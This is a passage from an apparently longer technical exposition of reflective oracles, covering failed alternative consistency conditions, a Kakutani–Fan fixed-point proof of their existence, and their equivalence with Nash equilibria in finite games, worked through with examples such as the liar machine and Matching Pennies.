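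Requiring a fair coin flip at every tie also fails. It works for the liar at threshold 1/2, but at threshold 0.3 the oracle must answer 1 on 70 percent of the liar's calls. The probability of answering 1 at a tie cannot depend only on the threshold either, because at 0.3 it must be 0.7 for the ordinary liar and about 0.637 for the liar that takes three answers.

A reflective oracle, like the sampling oracle, needs irrational answer probabilities. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself twice at threshold 1/2 and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability (1 − x)². Neither x = 0 nor x = 1 is correct, so (1 − x)² must equal 1/2, which gives x = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. This is irrational even though the threshold and the machine's output probability are both 1/2. The oracle's answer probabilities must therefore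 be able to take any value from 0 to 1 and to differ between machines.

### Exact numbers instead of yes-or-no answers

Another way to strengthen the condition is to have the oracle report q itself. A machine can defeat this oracle by requesting its own probability of outputting 1, then outputting 1 if the reported number is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The correct report would have been 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the oracle is wrong either way. Randomising the report does not help, because only one number would be exact.

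The same machine causes no contradiction if it estimates its output probability by binary search. Suppose it makes ten queries, then outputs 1 if the resulting interval lies below 1/2 and 0 if it lies above. The first query, at threshold 1/2, determines the output and the other nine don't affect it, so the machine behaves like the ordinary liar and outputs 1 with probability 1/2. The interval ends at 1/2 on half of the runs and begins there on the other half, and both intervals are correct. The machine can estimate its output probability to any precision, but the estimate can vary between runs, and this variation makes the oracle consistent.

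For the same reason, a machine may receive answers drawn with the answer probability x, but it must not be able to read x itself. Suppose a machine could look up x for a query about itself at threshold 1/2, then output 0 if x was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Its output would be the same on every run, so the oracle would have to give it a definite answer, with x equal to 0 or 1, and the machine would make either answer wrong. Leike and colleagues build a machine like this in their proof that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle. Their machine needs x only to within 1/3, which is enough to tell 0 from 1.

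### A tolerance around the threshold

A weaker condition could require the oracle to answer 1 when q is above p + 0.1 and 0 when q is below p − 0.1, and let it randomise anywhere in between. Every reflective oracle satisfies this condition, so it is consistent. It also allows the probability of answering 1 to rise linearly from 0 at q = p − 0.1 to 1 at q = p + 0.1, which removes the jump at the threshold.

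With this smooth rule, the liar at threshold 0.3 gets the answer 1 with probability 2/3 and outputs 1 with probability 1/3, which is near the threshold but no longer equal to it. Without the smooth rule, the tolerance permits any answer probability from 0.6 to 0.8, so the oracle no longer determines even the liar's behaviour exactly.

The loss of information is more serious for machines with no self-reference. C still outputs 1 with probability 0.3, but the oracle may now answer 1 about C at every threshold below 0.38 and 0 at every threshold above it. These are the answers a reflective oracle would give about a coin with probability 0.38 of heads, so a binary search would settle on 0.38 and further queries would never reveal the mistake.

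A smaller tolerance makes such errors smaller but does not eliminate them. Suppose an agent represents the comparison between two actions as an output probability q, with 1/2 meaning that they are equally good. Under any fixed tolerance, there are actions whose values differ by so little that the oracle's answers may lead the agent to choose the worse one every time. The 2015 condition leaves the oracle's answer unconstrained only when q is exactly 1/2, so neither action is worse in that case.

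## The fixed-point proof that a reflective oracle exists

To show that some table satisfies the reflectivity condition for every query at once, Fallenstein and colleagues state a theorem with two parts:

- (i) There is a reflective oracle.
- (ii) For any oracle O and any set of queries R, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and has the same answer probabilities as O outside R.

Part (i) follows from part (ii) when R contains every query, so the proof covers only part (ii). Later papers, including *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* and Kusum's, still cite this work for the existence of reflective oracles.

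The proof treats each complete table as a point in a space. It maps each table to the set of tables that would correctly describe how machines behave under the original table. A table that lies in its own set correctly describes how machines behave under it, and the proof shows that at least one such table exists.

### The liar machine as a picture

We can draw this map when only one entry matters. Take the liar machine L at threshold 1/2, and suppose the oracle answers 1 to the query (L, 1/2) with probability x. L then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. Let g(x) be the set of answer probabilities that would be correct for a machine with that output probability:

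- If x is below 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so g(x) contains only 1.
- If x is above 1/2, L outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so g(x) contains only 0.
- If x is exactly 1/2, there is a tie, so g(x) contains every number from 0 to 1.

This g is a set-valued map, meaning it sends each number to a set of numbers. A fixed point is an x in g(x), which means the oracle's answers are still correct after L has reacted to them.

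In a unit square with x on the horizontal axis and the members of g(x) on the vertical axis, the graph of g runs along the top edge from the left corner to the middle, drops straight down to the bottom edge, and continues along that edge to the right corner. Points on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right have equal coordinates, so a fixed point is a place where the diagonal meets the graph. They meet only at the centre of the square, halfway down the vertical segment, where x = 1/2.

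For the truth-teller machine at the same threshold, the graph is flipped. It runs along the bottom edge to the middle, rises to the top and continues along the top edge. The diagonal meets it at 0, 1/2 and 1, the three consistent answer probabilities for that machine.

The vertical segment represents the oracle's freedom to answer 1 with any probability at a tie. If we allowed only the answers 0 and 1 there, only the two ends of the segment would remain. The liar's diagonal would pass through the gap between them, so there would be no fixed point.

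### Why the diagonal must meet the graph

In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani proved a general theorem about set-valued maps. In one dimension, it concerns a map g from the interval between 0 and 1 to subsets of that interval, and it requires three things:

- Every set g(x) is non-empty.
- Every set g(x) is convex, meaning that it contains all the points between any two of its points.
- The graph is closed. If x₁, x₂, … approach x, and y₁, y₂, … approach y, with each yₙ in g(xₙ), then y is in g(x).

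Under these conditions, g has a fixed point, which we can prove by repeatedly halving the interval [0, 1]. Every member of g(0) is at least 0, and every member of g(1) is at most 1. At each step, we take the midpoint m of the current interval and choose any member of g(m). If that member is at least m, m becomes the new left end. Otherwise, m becomes the new right end. So for every interval [a, b] produced this way, g(a) has a member that is at least a, and g(b) has a member that is at most b.

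The intervals shrink to a single point x. The members chosen at the left ends may not converge, but they all lie between 0 and 1, so some subsequence of them converges to a limit y, which is at least x. Similarly, some subsequence of the members chosen at the right ends converges to a limit z, which is at most x. Because the graph of g is closed, y and z both lie in g(x). Since z ≤ x ≤ y and g(x) is convex, x also lies in g(x).

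The theorem therefore needs both closure and convexity, as the liar shows. Suppose the only permitted answer at a tie is 1. Each set g(x) is then convex, but the graph is not closed, because the permitted answer is 0 for every x slightly above 1/2, and 0 is not permitted at 1/2 itself. Now suppose both 0 and 1 are permitted at a tie, but nothing between them. The graph is then closed, but the set at 1/2 is not convex, so the halving argument fails at its last step. Deterministic oracles fail for this reason, since they can only answer 0 or 1.

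For the liar, closure requires that both definite answers be allowed at the tie, and convexity then requires that every answer probability between them be allowed too. Kakutani's theorem would therefore not apply here if the reflectivity condition left any less freedom at a tie.

### A table with two kinds of entry

For the full oracle, the proof uses a table made up of two functions. The first, query(M, p), is the probability that the new oracle O′ answers 1 to the query (M, p). The second, eval(M), is a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that M outputs 1 when run with O′. As in Christiano's sampling oracle, every state a machine can reach has its own entry.

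A machine together with its current state and the used part of its tape is a finite text, so we can number the table's entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. A table is then an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. The space of all tables, which Fallenstein and colleagues call A, is a cube with infinitely many dimensions, one for each entry.

A is convex, because a weighted average of two tables, taken entry by entry, is again a list of numbers between 0 and 1.

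We also need to define convergence for tables. The proof uses the product topology, in which a sequence of tables converges if each entry converges, possibly at different speeds. For example, suppose table n has a 1 in entry n and 0 everywhere else. These tables converge to the table of all zeros, because entry k is 0 in every table after table k, even though every table in the sequence contains a 1.

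With this notion of convergence, A is compact, meaning that every sequence of tables has a subsequence that converges to a table in A. To find such a subsequence, first choose one along which entry 1 converges, then a subsequence of that along which entry 2 also converges, and continue for every entry. Then take the first table of the first subsequence, the second table of the second, and so on. Every entry converges along this new sequence. Tychonoff's theorem gives compactness for products of any number of intervals. If we instead required the entries to converge uniformly, A would not be compact, because the sequence whose nth table has a 1 in entry n and 0 everywhere else would have no convergent subsequence.

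### The rules for the next table

The map f sends a pair (query, eval) to the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that obey certain rules. The rules for query′ apply the reflectivity condition, with eval in place of the true output probabilities:

- If (M, p) is in R and eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1.
- If (M, p) is in R and eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0.
- If (M, p) is in R and eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.
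- If (M, p) is not in R, then query′(M, p) is the answer probability of the given oracle O.

The rule for eval′(M) depends on what M does in its next step of computation:

| Next step of M | Value of eval′(M) |
|---|---|
| An ordinary step to state N | eval(N) |
| A coin flip that leads to N with probability r and to N′ otherwise | r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′) |
| Halting | 1 if the output is 1, 0 if it is 0, any number from 0 to 1 for another output |
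| A query (M′, p) that leads to N on answer 0 and to N′ on answer 1 | (1 − x)·eval(N) + x·eval(N′), where x = query(M′, p) |

These rules are almost the same as those of the sampling oracle, whose existence proof needed only Brouwer's theorem. They differ in the last row, where the probability of an answer now comes from query, so only the rules for query′ have a jump at each threshold.

At a fixed point, the new pair can be the same as the old one. For the liar at threshold 1/2, let x be query(L, 1/2). L moves to a state that goes on to output 1 after answer 0, and to one that goes on to output 0 after answer 1. At a fixed point these states have eval entries of 1 and 0, so eval(L) = 1 − x. The rules for query′ then allow only x = 1/2, as in the picture of the square, which combined the two sets of rules into a single map.

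Setting each entry to the machine's true output probability, instead of using the rules for eval′, would break the closed graph, because a true output probability can jump when an answer probability changes slightly. Recall C, the machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3. Let V be a machine that repeats the query (C, 0.3) until it receives the answer 1, then outputs 1. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. If x is positive, V almost surely outputs 1. If x is 0, V runs forever without output. V's probability of outputting 1 therefore stays at 1 as x falls towards 0, then drops to 0 when x reaches 0.

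The one-step rules avoid this jump. At a fixed point they give eval(V) = x + (1 − x)·eval(V), because answer 1 makes V output 1 and answer 0 returns V to its starting state. If x is positive, the only solution is eval(V) = 1. If x is 0, any value satisfies the equation, including the limiting value 1.

### Checking the conditions

The extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions is often called the Kakutani–Fan theorem. Benya_Fallenstein had already used it in January 2015, in the proof for oracles with longer outputs, and stated it roughly as follows. Let A be a non-empty, convex and compact subset of a locally convex topological vector space, and let f map each point of A to a subset of A. If every f(a) is non-empty, convex and compact, and f has a closed graph, then some a in A lies in f(a).

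A topological vector space is a space of vectors in which addition and multiplication by numbers are continuous. It is locally convex if every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods. The space of all infinite lists of real numbers, with entry-by-entry convergence, is a locally convex topological vector space that contains the cube A.

For any given pair (query, eval), the rules treat each entry of the new pair separately, either fixing its value or allowing every number from 0 to 1. The set f(query, eval) is therefore a box. It is non-empty because the rules never conflict, since eval(M) cannot be both above and below p, and they only fix values between 0 and 1. Every value they fix for eval′ is 0, 1, a copy of an old entry or an average of two old entries. The set is convex because a box contains the segment between any two of its points. It also contains the limits of its sequences,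 so it is closed, and a closed subset of a compact space is compact.

We still have to check that the graph is closed. Suppose that the pairs (queryₙ, evalₙ) converge to (query, eval), that the pairs (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) converge to (query′, eval′), and that for every n the second pair obeys the rules for the first. We need to show that (query′, eval′) obeys the rules for (query, eval), which we can check one entry at a time.

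Each rule that fixes a value of eval′ is an equation that combines at most three old entries by addition and multiplication. Both sides of the equation converge, so it also holds for the limits. Entries of query′ outside R are the same for every n, so the limit has the same values there.

Suppose that (M, p) is in R and eval(M) > p. Since evalₙ(M) converges to eval(M), evalₙ(M) is also above p for all large enough n. For those n, query′ₙ(M, p) is 1, so the limit query′(M, p) is 1, as the rule requires. The case eval(M) < p works in the same way. If eval(M) = p, the rule allows any value. The strict inequalities matter because values strictly below p can converge to p, so a rule that also applied when eval(M) = p could fail in the limit.

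All the conditions of the theorem hold, so f has a fixed point.

### From finitely many dimensions to infinitely many

Kakutani's theorem covers finite-dimensional spaces. Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg each published an extension to infinite dimensions in 1952, and Fallenstein and colleagues cite Fan's. In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, Glicksberg (1952) derives the infinite-dimensional case from the finite-dimensional one by approximation.

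For tables, the argument begins with a tolerance, such as an error of at most 1/100 in each of the first 100 entries and any error elsewhere. Because A is compact, we can choose finitely many tables such that every table in A is within the tolerance of one of them. All the mixtures of these tables form a finite-dimensional shape. On this shape we define a looser map, which sends each table a to the set of all tables in the shape that are within the tolerance of some member of f(a). Kakutani's theorem applies to the looser map and gives a table a that is within the tolerance of some member of f(a).

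We repeat this with tolerances that shrink to zero. By compactness, the approximate fixed points accumulate at some table a. Because the graph of f is closed, a lies in f(a), so a is an exact fixed point.

In his paper, Glicksberg used the theorem to show that games with continuous payoffs and infinitely many possible strategies have Nash equilibria.

### From a fixed point to correct answers

A fixed point only shows that the table is consistent from one step to the next. The remaining task is to prove that eval(M) has the right relation to what M does over a whole run. Define the new oracle O′ by letting it answer 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). Write P_T(M, 1) and P_T(M, 0) for the probabilities that M, run with O′, outputs 1 or 0 within T steps. Then for every machine M and every T,

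P_T(M, 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P_T(M, 0).

The proof is by induction on T. For T = 0, no machine has output anything yet, so the claim is just that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that the claim holds for T steps and consider T + 1. If M halts on its next step, the rule for halting gives the claim directly. If M makes an oracle call that leads to N on answer 0 and to N′ on answer 1, and the answer probability is x, then

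P_{T+1}(M, 1) = (1 − x)·P_T(N, 1) + x·P_T(N′, 1).

By assumption, P_T(N, 1) is at most eval(N), and P_T(N′, 1) is at most eval(N′). The right-hand side is therefore at most (1 − x)·eval(N) + x·eval(N′), which equals eval(M) at a fixed point. The same calculation with output 0 gives the upper bound. Coin flips work like oracle calls with a known probability, and an ordinary step passes the bounds from N to M.

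The calculation for an oracle call assumes, by convention, that each call is an independent draw. If later answers could depend on earlier ones, the chance that N′ outputs 1 would depend on how M reached that state, so a single entry eval(N′) could not describe it.

The appendix states the upper bound as the probability that M returns something other than 0 within T steps. Read literally, this bound counts only finished runs, so it is too small for a machine that needs more than T steps to output 1. The induction works if the bound also counts unfinished runs, which makes it 1 − P_T(M, 0).

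The bounds close in as T grows. Take the machine that flips a fair coin until it gets heads and then outputs 1. After n flips, the lower bound is 1 − 1/2ⁿ and the upper bound is 1, so eval must be exactly 1. In the limit, for every machine,

P(M outputs 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

If M almost surely halts with output 0 or 1, the two ends are equal, and eval(M) is M's true output probability. The rules for query then become the two clauses of the reflectivity condition, so O′ is reflective on R.

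If M may run forever, the ends can differ, and eval(M) can be any value between them that is consistent with the rest of the table. For a machine that outputs 1 on heads and loops forever on tails, eval(M) lies between 1/2 and 1. The proof therefore shows more than the theorem states, because even for such a machine the oracle's answers switch at a single cutoff, eval(M). The proof does not require machines to halt, so R can be any set of pairs (M, p). This avoids a possible circularity in part (i), since we do not know which pairs count as queries for O′ until we have O′.

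### Fixing part of the oracle in advance

Part (ii) requires only one extra rule, which copies the answers of O into every entry outside R. Those entries are constant, so the conditions for the fixed-point theorem still hold. For example, if O always answers 0 and R contains only (L, 1/2), then O′ answers L's query with a fair coin flip and every other query with 0.

Benya_Fallenstein's version from January allowed some entries of both query and eval to be fixed in advance, but required the finished oracle to be correct everywhere. Therefore, for every way of filling in the other entries, there had to be a next table that satisfied the rules and kept the fixed entries unchanged. Otherwise, f could send some table to the empty set and the theorem would not apply. The published version does not need this condition because it exempts the fixed entries from the rules.

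Wyeth and colleagues use the published version to obtain an oracle that is correct on every query. They start with a set of machines that query the oracle only about one another, and an oracle that answers correctly about all of them. They let R contain the queries about every other machine and apply part (ii). The new oracle is correct on R and gives the same answers as the old one about the original machines. Those machines make no other queries, so they behave as before and the old answers about them are still correct. The new oracle is therefore reflective on all queries. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a set of independent vectors to a basis.

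The truth-teller K at threshold 0.3 is a simple case because it queries the oracle only about itself. We can choose 0, 0.3 or 1 as the answer probability for (K, 0.3) and fill in the matching answers about K at all other thresholds. Each choice is correct for K alone, so each extends to a complete reflective oracle, which proves that at least three exist. Checking K's own entry would not prove this, because it would not rule out a contradiction elsewhere in the table.

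The original machines must not query the oracle about anything outside their own set. Suppose a machine N in the set queries (K, 0.3), where K is outside the set, and outputs the answer. Suppose also that the original oracle always answers 1 to this query, so N always outputs 1. If we keep only that oracle's answers about N, part (ii) gives a new oracle that is correct about K but may answer 0 to the query. N then outputs 0, and the kept answers about N are wrong.

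### When sequences are not enough

The check that the graph is closed used sequences of tables, but the appendix doesn't justify why sequences are enough. They are enough if the space is metrizable, meaning that some measure of distance between points gives the same notion of closeness, but in other spaces they may not be. Cole Wyeth called this point a nitpick in a comment on Benya_Fallenstein's January post. The form of Kakutani's theorem that Fan published requires f to be upper semicontinuous, which is equivalent to having a closed graph when the sets are closed and the space is compact.

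Sequences can fail to show whether a set is closed when tables have one entry for every real number instead of one for every whole number. Consider the set of such tables with only countably many non-zero entries, meaning that we can number those entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. The limit of any sequence of these tables also has only countably many non-zero entries, so it is in the set. But the set is not closed, because the table of all ones is outside it and every neighbourhood of that table contains a member of the set. A neighbourhood in the product topology restricts only finitely many entries, and some table in the set has ones in those entries and zeros elsewhere.

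The tables in the proof have only countably many entries, so this cannot happen. One way to measure the distance between two tables is to multiply the difference in entry n by 1/2ⁿ and add up the results for all n. Two tables are then close exactly when they nearly agree on a long initial part of the list.

Wyeth and colleagues complete the argument using a theorem from Walter Rudin's textbook *Functional Analysis* instead of defining an explicit metric. The theorem states that a topological vector space is metrizable if it has a countable local base, which is a sequence of neighbourhoods of zero such that every neighbourhood of zero contains one of them. Their nth neighbourhood restricts the first n entries to within 1/n of zero and leaves the others free. They also check that the sets are non-empty and convex, which the 2015 appendix treats as clear, and extend the proof to machines that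 output symbols from a larger alphabet.

The gap was in the presentation. The January post noted that sequences suffice because the entries are countable, but the published appendix omitted this remark. Glicksberg's version of the theorem also avoids the gap, because he defines a closed graph with nets, which generalise sequences and work in every topological space. Each rule of f involves only a few entries, so the argument for sequences applies unchanged to nets, and no distance is needed.

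### Many fixed points and no method for finding one

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, and the truth-teller shows that there can be several. The set of fixed points need not be convex, even though the space of tables is. For example, one reflective oracle may answer the truth-teller's query at threshold 0.3 with 0, and another may answer it with 1. Averaging the two tables gives a probability of 1/2 that the answer is 1, which the reflectivity condition does not permit.

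The proof also gives no way to find a fixed point. An obvious method is to start with any table and apply the rules repeatedly, but this fails even for the liar. Suppose the entries for L's halting states are already correct, and start with query(L, 1/2) = 0 and eval(L) = 0. The next four steps are:

| Step | query(L, 1/2) | eval(L) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
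| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The values cycle forever and never approach the fixed point, where both are 1/2. The general proof avoids such cycles by using compactness to choose a convergent subsequence, but compactness does not show which subsequence converges or how far along it to look.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore describe the argument as non-constructive. It left open the possibility that the probabilities in a reflective oracle are too complicated for any formula of arithmetic to define. Leike and colleagues later ruled this out for at least one reflective oracle by building it as the limit of a computable sequence of finite tables.

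## Reflective oracles and Nash equilibria, in both directions

The existence proof relies on Kakutani's theorem, which is also a standard way to show that games have Nash equilibria. We can turn a finite game into oracle queries whose correct answers form an equilibrium, and we can turn many finite sets of queries into a game whose equilibria supply correct answers. Jessica Taylor announced a draft on this equivalence on 6 February 2015, and noted that she had first argued for it in a forum comment (jessicata, 2015, *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*). The full proofs appeared in the paper by Fallenstein and colleagues that August.

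In a normal-form game, each player chooses an action without seeing the others' choices, and a table gives every player's payoff for each combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of mixed strategy for each player such that no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Equivalently, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best replies to the others' strategies.

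### An agent that makes one oracle call

Fallenstein and colleagues model an agent's environment as a probabilistic oracle machine W, which simulates the world and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, W first draws one of the agent's hypotheses, each with the probability the agent assigns it, and simulates that world. W includes the agent's own program, A. A second machine, W_A(a), simulates the same world but replaces the agent's choice with the action a.

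A utility function u gives each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1. Let U(a) be the expected utility of the outcome of W_A(a). An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, should choose whichever has the higher expected utility, and may choose either if they are equal. To compare them, we define a machine E that works as follows:

1. Run W_A(1) and W_A(0), and look up the utilities u₁ and u₀ of the two outcomes.
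2. Compute (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.
3. Flip a coin with this probability of heads. Output 1 on heads and 0 on tails.

The difference u₁ − u₀ lies between −1 and 1, so the number in step 2 lies between 0 and 1. Averaging over all runs gives E's output probability:

q = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2.

The agent makes the query (E, 1/2) and takes the answer as its action, so A = O(E, 1/2). By Theorem 3.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues, A is certain to return an action that maximises expected utility if and only if O is reflective on (E, 1/2).

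The agent must choose 1 for certain if U(1) > U(0), and 0 for certain if U(1) < U(0). By the formula for q, the first inequality holds exactly when q > 1/2, and the second exactly when q < 1/2. Since the agent's action is the oracle's answer, these requirements are the two clauses of the reflectivity condition for (E, 1/2). If the actions are equally good, q is 1/2, and neither the agent's requirements nor the reflectivity clauses apply.

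For example, suppose the agent receives $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1, with utilities 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so a reflective oracle always answers 0. The answer is just as reliable when the expected utilities are close and the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose action 1 has utility 0.5 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while action 0 has utility 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.2 otherwise. Their expected utilities are 0.35 and 0.34, so q is 0.505 and the oracle always answers 1.

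The agent only writes E's description in a query and never runs E, so it halts after one oracle call, however complicated the world that E simulates. Other machines can therefore simulate the agent without risking an endless loop.

### What would happen if the agent acted differently

The definition of E depends on what W_A(a) does for an action the agent does not take. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a robot inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to local rules. To see what would happen if the robot took action a, we simulate the grid and replace the output signal of the robot's decision-making component with a. This changes only what that signal causes.

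This is the approach of causal decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are psychological twins who think alike. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other does too, but it doesn't cause the other to. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting.

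An agent that uses E also defects. Suppose each player gets utility 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Action 1 is to defect, and action 0 is to cooperate. If the twin defects with probability s, then U(1) = 1 − 0.8s and U(0) = 0.6 − 0.6s, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.7 − 0.1s. This is at least 0.6 for every s, so the oracle always answers 1, and both twins defect and get 0.2 each.

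Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argues that normal-form games require this causal reading because they assume that each player's choice is independent of the others'. A player may take their own choice as evidence of what an opponent has predicted, but must hold the opponent's action fixed when comparing that choice with an alternative.

Reflective oracles satisfy this independence assumption because separate calls are independent draws. Once we fix the oracle, one twin's action gives no further evidence about the other's, even if their programs are identical. W_A(a) gives a value to every action, including those the agent never takes. If we instead defined the value of cooperating as the expected utility conditional on the agent's cooperating, it would be undefined for an agent that always defects, because that agent cooperates with probability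 0.

### More than two actions

With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then compares action 2 with the winner, and so on. This takes k − 1 oracle calls for k actions. For actions 0, 1 and 2 with expected utilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the first comparison gives q = 0.65, so action 1 wins. The second gives q = 0.45, so action 1 wins again. The agent has to remember the current winner, since repeating an oracle call could produce a different answer if the two actions were tied.

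This procedure lets the agent randomise among equally good actions with any probabilities. If all three actions are tied, the oracle can choose action 1 over action 0 half the time, then choose action 2 over the winner a third of the time. The agent then takes each action with probability 1/3.

### Several agents in the same world

Suppose the world contains n agents with two actions each. A machine F takes all their actions and returns an outcome. For agent i, the machine W_i(a) runs F with a as agent i's action and runs the other agents' programs to get their actions. We define E_i from W_i and agent i's utility function as before, and let A_i = O(E_i, 1/2).

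These definitions are circular. With two agents, E₁ runs A₂, which contains the description of E₂, which contains A₁. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write such programs. They also halt, because A₂ makes a single oracle call and stops.

Let s_i be the probability that agent i chooses action 1, which is also the oracle's answer probability for (E_i, 1/2). Consider the normal-form game in which each player's payoff for a combination of actions is that player's expected utility from F's outcome. By Theorem 4.1, s₁, …, s_n form a Nash equilibrium of this game exactly when the oracle is reflective on all n queries (E_i, 1/2).

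When E_i runs the other agents, each calls the oracle independently, so they act like independent players with mixed strategies s_j. By Theorem 3.1, agent i gives positive probability only to best replies if and only if the oracle is reflective on (E_i, 1/2). The strategies form an equilibrium when this holds for every agent.

If F returns the list of actions, we can choose the utility functions to represent any finite game with two actions per player and rational payoffs, after rescaling the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Every reflective oracle then produces an equilibrium of that game.

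Conversely, for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. By Theorem 4.1, the equilibrium probabilities are correct answers to the n queries, and the agents make no other queries. These answers therefore extend to a complete reflective oracle by part (ii) of the existence theorem, as they did for the truth-teller.

### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, player 1 wins if the two coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Let action 1 be heads, let a win have utility 1 and a loss utility 0, and let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads.

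Player 1 wins with probability s₂ by choosing heads and 1 − s₂ by choosing tails. E₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability

(s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂.

Player 2 wins with probability 1 − s₁ by choosing heads and with probability s₁ by choosing tails. The same calculation gives E₂ an output probability of 1 − s₁.

These are the same conditions as for the two machines that split the liar between them, so the same reasoning applies. If s₂ were above 1/2, s₁ would have to be 1, which would force s₂ to be 0. If s₂ were below 1/2, s₁ would have to be 0, which would force s₂ to be 1. So s₂ is 1/2. This requires a tie for E₂, which makes s₁ equal to 1/2 as well.

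Each player therefore shows heads half the time, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium. All the randomness comes from the oracle, since neither program flips a coin to choose its action.

### From queries to a game

For the opposite direction, we start with a set of queries R = {(M₁, p₁), …, (M_n, p_n)} and construct a game from it. Theorem 5.1 requires R to meet three conditions:

- R is finite.
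- R is closed, meaning that its machines make only queries in R, whatever answers they receive.
- R is bounded, meaning that for some number B, none of its machines ever makes more than B oracle calls in a run.

The set containing only the liar machine's query about itself meets all three conditions, with B = 1. If R contains a query about a machine that queries a coin-flipping machine, R must also contain the query about the coin-flipping machine. No bounded set can contain a query about a machine that repeats a query until the answer is 1.

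Let x_i be the oracle's answer probability for query i. Because the number of calls is bounded, each machine's output probability is a polynomial in x₁, …, x_n. For example, suppose a machine makes queries 1 and 2 once each and outputs 1 if the answers differ. Its output probability is

x₁(1 − x₂) + (1 − x₁)x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

In general, each term of the polynomial is a coefficient times a product of powers of the answer probabilities, and no exponent is greater than B.

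The game has one main player for each query, and the probability that main player i chooses action 1 will serve as x_i. Action 0 gives main player i the fixed payoff p_i. We want the expected payoff of action 1 to equal M_i's output probability. The player would then choose 1 if that probability is above p_i, choose 0 if it is below, and could mix if they are equal, which matches the reflectivity condition on the oracle.

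The main players alone can't produce this payoff. A term such as x₁² is the probability that two independent draws are both 1, but main player 1 makes only one choice. A machine that queries the oracle about itself creates another problem. To evaluate action 1, we assume that the player chooses it, so the payoff cannot depend on the player's own probability of choosing it.

Taylor's original argument required repeated calls within a program to return the same stored answer. The published construction keeps the calls independent by adding B copies of each main player, who choose independently with the same probability. For example, for the term −2x₁x₂, action 1 has a payoff of −2 if one copy of player 1 and one copy of player 2 both choose 1, and 0 otherwise. For x₁², the payoff is 1 if two copies of player 1 both choose 1. Adding these payoffs gives the whole polynomial.

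### Making the copies match

Each copy player has an auxiliary player as an opponent, and their payoffs force the copy to have the same mixed strategy as its main player:

- The copy player gets 1 for choosing the same action as the auxiliary player, and 0 otherwise.
- The auxiliary player gets 1 for choosing the same action as the main player when the copy player does not, and 0 otherwise.

Let x be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and y the probability that the copy player does. If the auxiliary player chooses 0, it wins when the main player chooses 0 and the copy player chooses 1, which has probability (1 − x)y. If it chooses 1, it wins with probability x(1 − y). The first probability minus the second is y − x.

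If y were greater than x, the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy player would then choose 0 to match it, so y would be 0, which is not greater than x. If y were less than x, the auxiliary player would always choose 1 and the copy player would match it, so y would be 1, which is not less than x. So y = x at every equilibrium.

There are n main players, nB copy players and nB auxiliary players, or n(2B + 1) in all. The game is finite, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. We define an oracle that answers 1 to each query i in R with the probability that main player i chooses 1 in this equilibrium, and always answers 0 to queries outside R. This oracle is reflective on R.

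The game can be much larger than the computation it represents. For example, a machine that runs a five-step binary search for a coin's output probability might use any of 31 thresholds, so R must contain all 31 queries. If we add one query about the searching machine itself, then n = 32 and B = 5, which gives 352 players.

### A game with five players

Suppose a machine queries the oracle about itself twice at threshold 1/2, and outputs 0 if both answers are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². The machine makes two calls to the oracle, both with the same query, so the game has 1 × (2 × 2 + 1) = 5 players.

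| Player | Payoff | Equilibrium probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main player | Action 0 pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 if both copies choose 1, and 1 otherwise | 1/√2 |
| Each of two copies | 1 for matching its auxiliary player, otherwise 0 | 1/√2 |
| Each of two auxiliary players | 1 for matching the main player when its copy does not, otherwise 0 | 1/2 |

To find these probabilities, suppose the main player always chooses 0. The copies do the same, so action 1 would have a payoff of 1, which is better than the 1/2 from action 0. If the main player always chooses 1, so do the copies, and action 1 has a payoff of 0, which is worse than 1/2. The main player must therefore mix, which requires both actions to have the same expected payoff. This gives 1 − x² = 1/2, so x = 1/√2, or about 0.707. Each copy also mixes, so its auxiliary player must choose each action half the time.

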